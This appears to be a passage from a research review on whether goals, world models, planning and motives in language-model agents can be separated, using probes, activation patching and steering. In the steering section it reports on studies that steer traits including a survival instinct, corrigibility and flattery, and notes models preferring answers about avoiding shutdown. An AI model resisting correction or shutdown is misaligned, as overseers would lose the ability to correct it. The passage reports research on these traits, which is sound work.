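A model that wanders around a grid may have a weak goal or may be bad at navigating grids. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to distinguish these explanations by comparing a model's moves with its internal representation of the grid. GPT-OSS-20B ran ten times on each of 300 fully visible grids, which ranged from 7-by-7 to 15-by-15 and from open floors to mazes.

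The model chose the best available move 97.3 per cent of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent in the largest, and its rate fell from 100 per cent on open floors to 66.6 per cent in mazes. If that rate measured the strength of a goal, adding walls would weaken the model's goal of reaching the same square. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping start and finish made no reliable difference.

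The researchers next trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity. The resulting maps usually placed the model and the goal near the right squares but recorded walls poorly. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's mistakes would have been correct moves on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

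That figure needs some caution because there are only four moves, and two are often equally good, so a mistaken move will sometimes suit a mistaken map by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed one did (about 87 per cent against 82.5 per cent). The researchers suggest that picking a single most likely position for the model and the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several likely positions, the reconstructed maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, though more permissive maps would tend to account for more moves anyway.

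The study shows one half of a double dissociation between goals and world model: the world model was faulty while the goal was apparently intact. A separate experiment may show the other half, a faulty goal with an intact world model. The researchers put a useless key in some grids that had no door. The model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs but picked up the key in 17 per cent, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves led towards the key. It may have acquired an extra goal from games in which keys matter, or it may have believed that it would need the key. A reconstructed map for these grids could help decide between the two explanations, but the researchers didn't report one.

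GPT-OSS-20B was also tested on Luo and colleagues' grid task. A probe could recover its entire map in 72 per cent of states, yet more than a third of its moves were wrong. Together, the studies suggest that the model had an accurate map but planned poorly in this task, and had a poor map but planned reasonably well in the other. However, the studies used different tasks and probes, and neither damaged the map or the planning.

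Arghal and colleagues tried to change the model's representation of the grid by copying activity from a grid in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. Changing one layer at the positions their probes had read had no effect. Only changing all layers at once affected the model's moves, and only at certain positions in the text. The timing of a lesion could matter too, because after the model had reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the reconstructed maps fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, while that of a probe for the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent.

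Stronger models can have the same trouble. When the researchers hid parts of the grid, GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced its path for no reason and walked towards known dead ends. Someone who saw only its moves might conclude that it barely cared about the goal. An easy version of the task, like the open square in the simulated town, would help rule out that mistake.

### Steering motives and traits

Steering can also change the motives and traits that a language model expresses. The steering vector is usually the average difference in the model's activity between answers that show a trait and answers that show its opposite.

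In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) applied this method to seven behaviours in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. The behaviours included a survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Raj chose the strength of each intervention using one set of questions, then tested the intervention at that strength on new ones. An intervention passed if it still changed the behaviour and accuracy on three tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within a set limit.

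| Largest loss of accuracy allowed | Interventions that passed |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 37.5% |
| 3 percentage points | 72.7% |
| 5 percentage points | 76.8% |

Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit, which follows Sternberg's advice to show that an ability was spared. The low figure in the top row therefore doesn't mean that most interventions did serious harm. If steering changed 100 answers out of 1,500, half for the better and half for the worse, accuracy would be unchanged, but the lower end of the interval would be a drop of more than one point.

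Raj's results supply only half of a double dissociation. They show a changed motive with knowledge largely spared, but not a loss of knowledge with the motive unchanged. The three tests used multiple-choice questions and didn't measure planning. Some interventions that passed still harmed abilities that Raj had not protected. The motives are preferences between two written answers, so a model that chooses the answer about avoiding shutdown might do nothing to avoid shutdown when acting as an agent.

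An ability can also seem spared because the intervention was barely applied when that ability was tested. *PERSONA* (2026) found that steering a model's personality preserved or slightly improved its score on a test of general knowledge. But the method adjusts the steering strength for each question, and on that test it set the strength close to zero. The result is therefore weak evidence that personality and knowledge are separate.

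Most steering studies measure only the target trait and a few others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured 67 behaviours each time they steered one, in three models. Steering a behaviour had about 22 to 33 detectable side effects, or 33 to 50 per cent of those possible. The typical side effect changed a score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, while steering with random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. In one model, steering towards more initiative changed 36 other behaviours.

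A single pattern, from brief answers to elaborate ones, accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in these effects, so many apparent links between traits may come from one shared change in style. Steering one model towards thoroughness also made it admit uncertainty more often, while steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Between 18 and 26 per cent of the pairs of behaviours that affected each other showed opposite effects like these, so no single measure of similarity between two steering vectors could predict both effects.

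This design comes closest to what double dissociation requires, because it steers each behaviour in turn and measures all the others. In a model where steering one behaviour detectably changes another in only a third of cases, some pairs must show no detectable effect in either direction, although the study could miss effects smaller than about 0.1. But the behaviours are traits such as thoroughness and concision, not the components of agency.

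Side effects were common in other comparisons too. *SteeringSafety* (2025) examined 990 effects on untargeted aspects of safety. Of these, 515 were harmful and 343 were beneficial. The harmful effects were also larger, and accounted for 84.3 per cent of the sum of squared effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that side effects generally grow as steering becomes more effective, and that no steering method it tested balanced effectiveness and side effects better than a written instruction.

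Steering towards a trait also reveals little if the model already has it. Zeng and Emami (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in two models and found that the models ordinarily showed all nine of the traits classed as "agentic". Steering produced the largest gains in traits that the models normally avoid, such as exaggeration and flattery. To learn whether a model can lose one agentic trait by itself, researchers will have to steer against that trait and measure what remains.

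### How much of each double dissociation exists

The table compares each proposed split with the evidence from trained networks. "Both halves" means that researchers have seen both patterns, though not necessarily in the same network or by intervening.

| Split | Halves found | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and planning | Both, in different networks | A maze network changed its destination and still found its way (Mini and colleagues); a Sokoban network changed its route and still solved the level (Bush and colleagues) | Both patterns in one network, and proof that the maze network's goal changed rather than its map |
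| World model and planning | Both, from probes only | Accurate map and poor moves (Luo and colleagues); poor map and moves that suited it (Arghal and colleagues) | Interventions that damage each in turn |
| Goals and world model | One, from probes only | Poor map and a goal that seemed intact (Arghal and colleagues) | A changed goal with a map known to be intact |
| Readable value and choice | One, from probes only | Correct value and a bad choice (Luo and colleagues) | Good choices after an ablation removes the value |
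| Motives and general knowledge | One | Changed motives with knowledge largely spared (Raj) | Reduced knowledge with motives unchanged |
| One trait and another | Both, for some pairs | Pairs with no detectable effect either way (Ong and colleagues) | The same test on components of agency |
| Capacity to act and any other component | None inside a network | Only changes to the harness, such as removing its tools | Both patterns |
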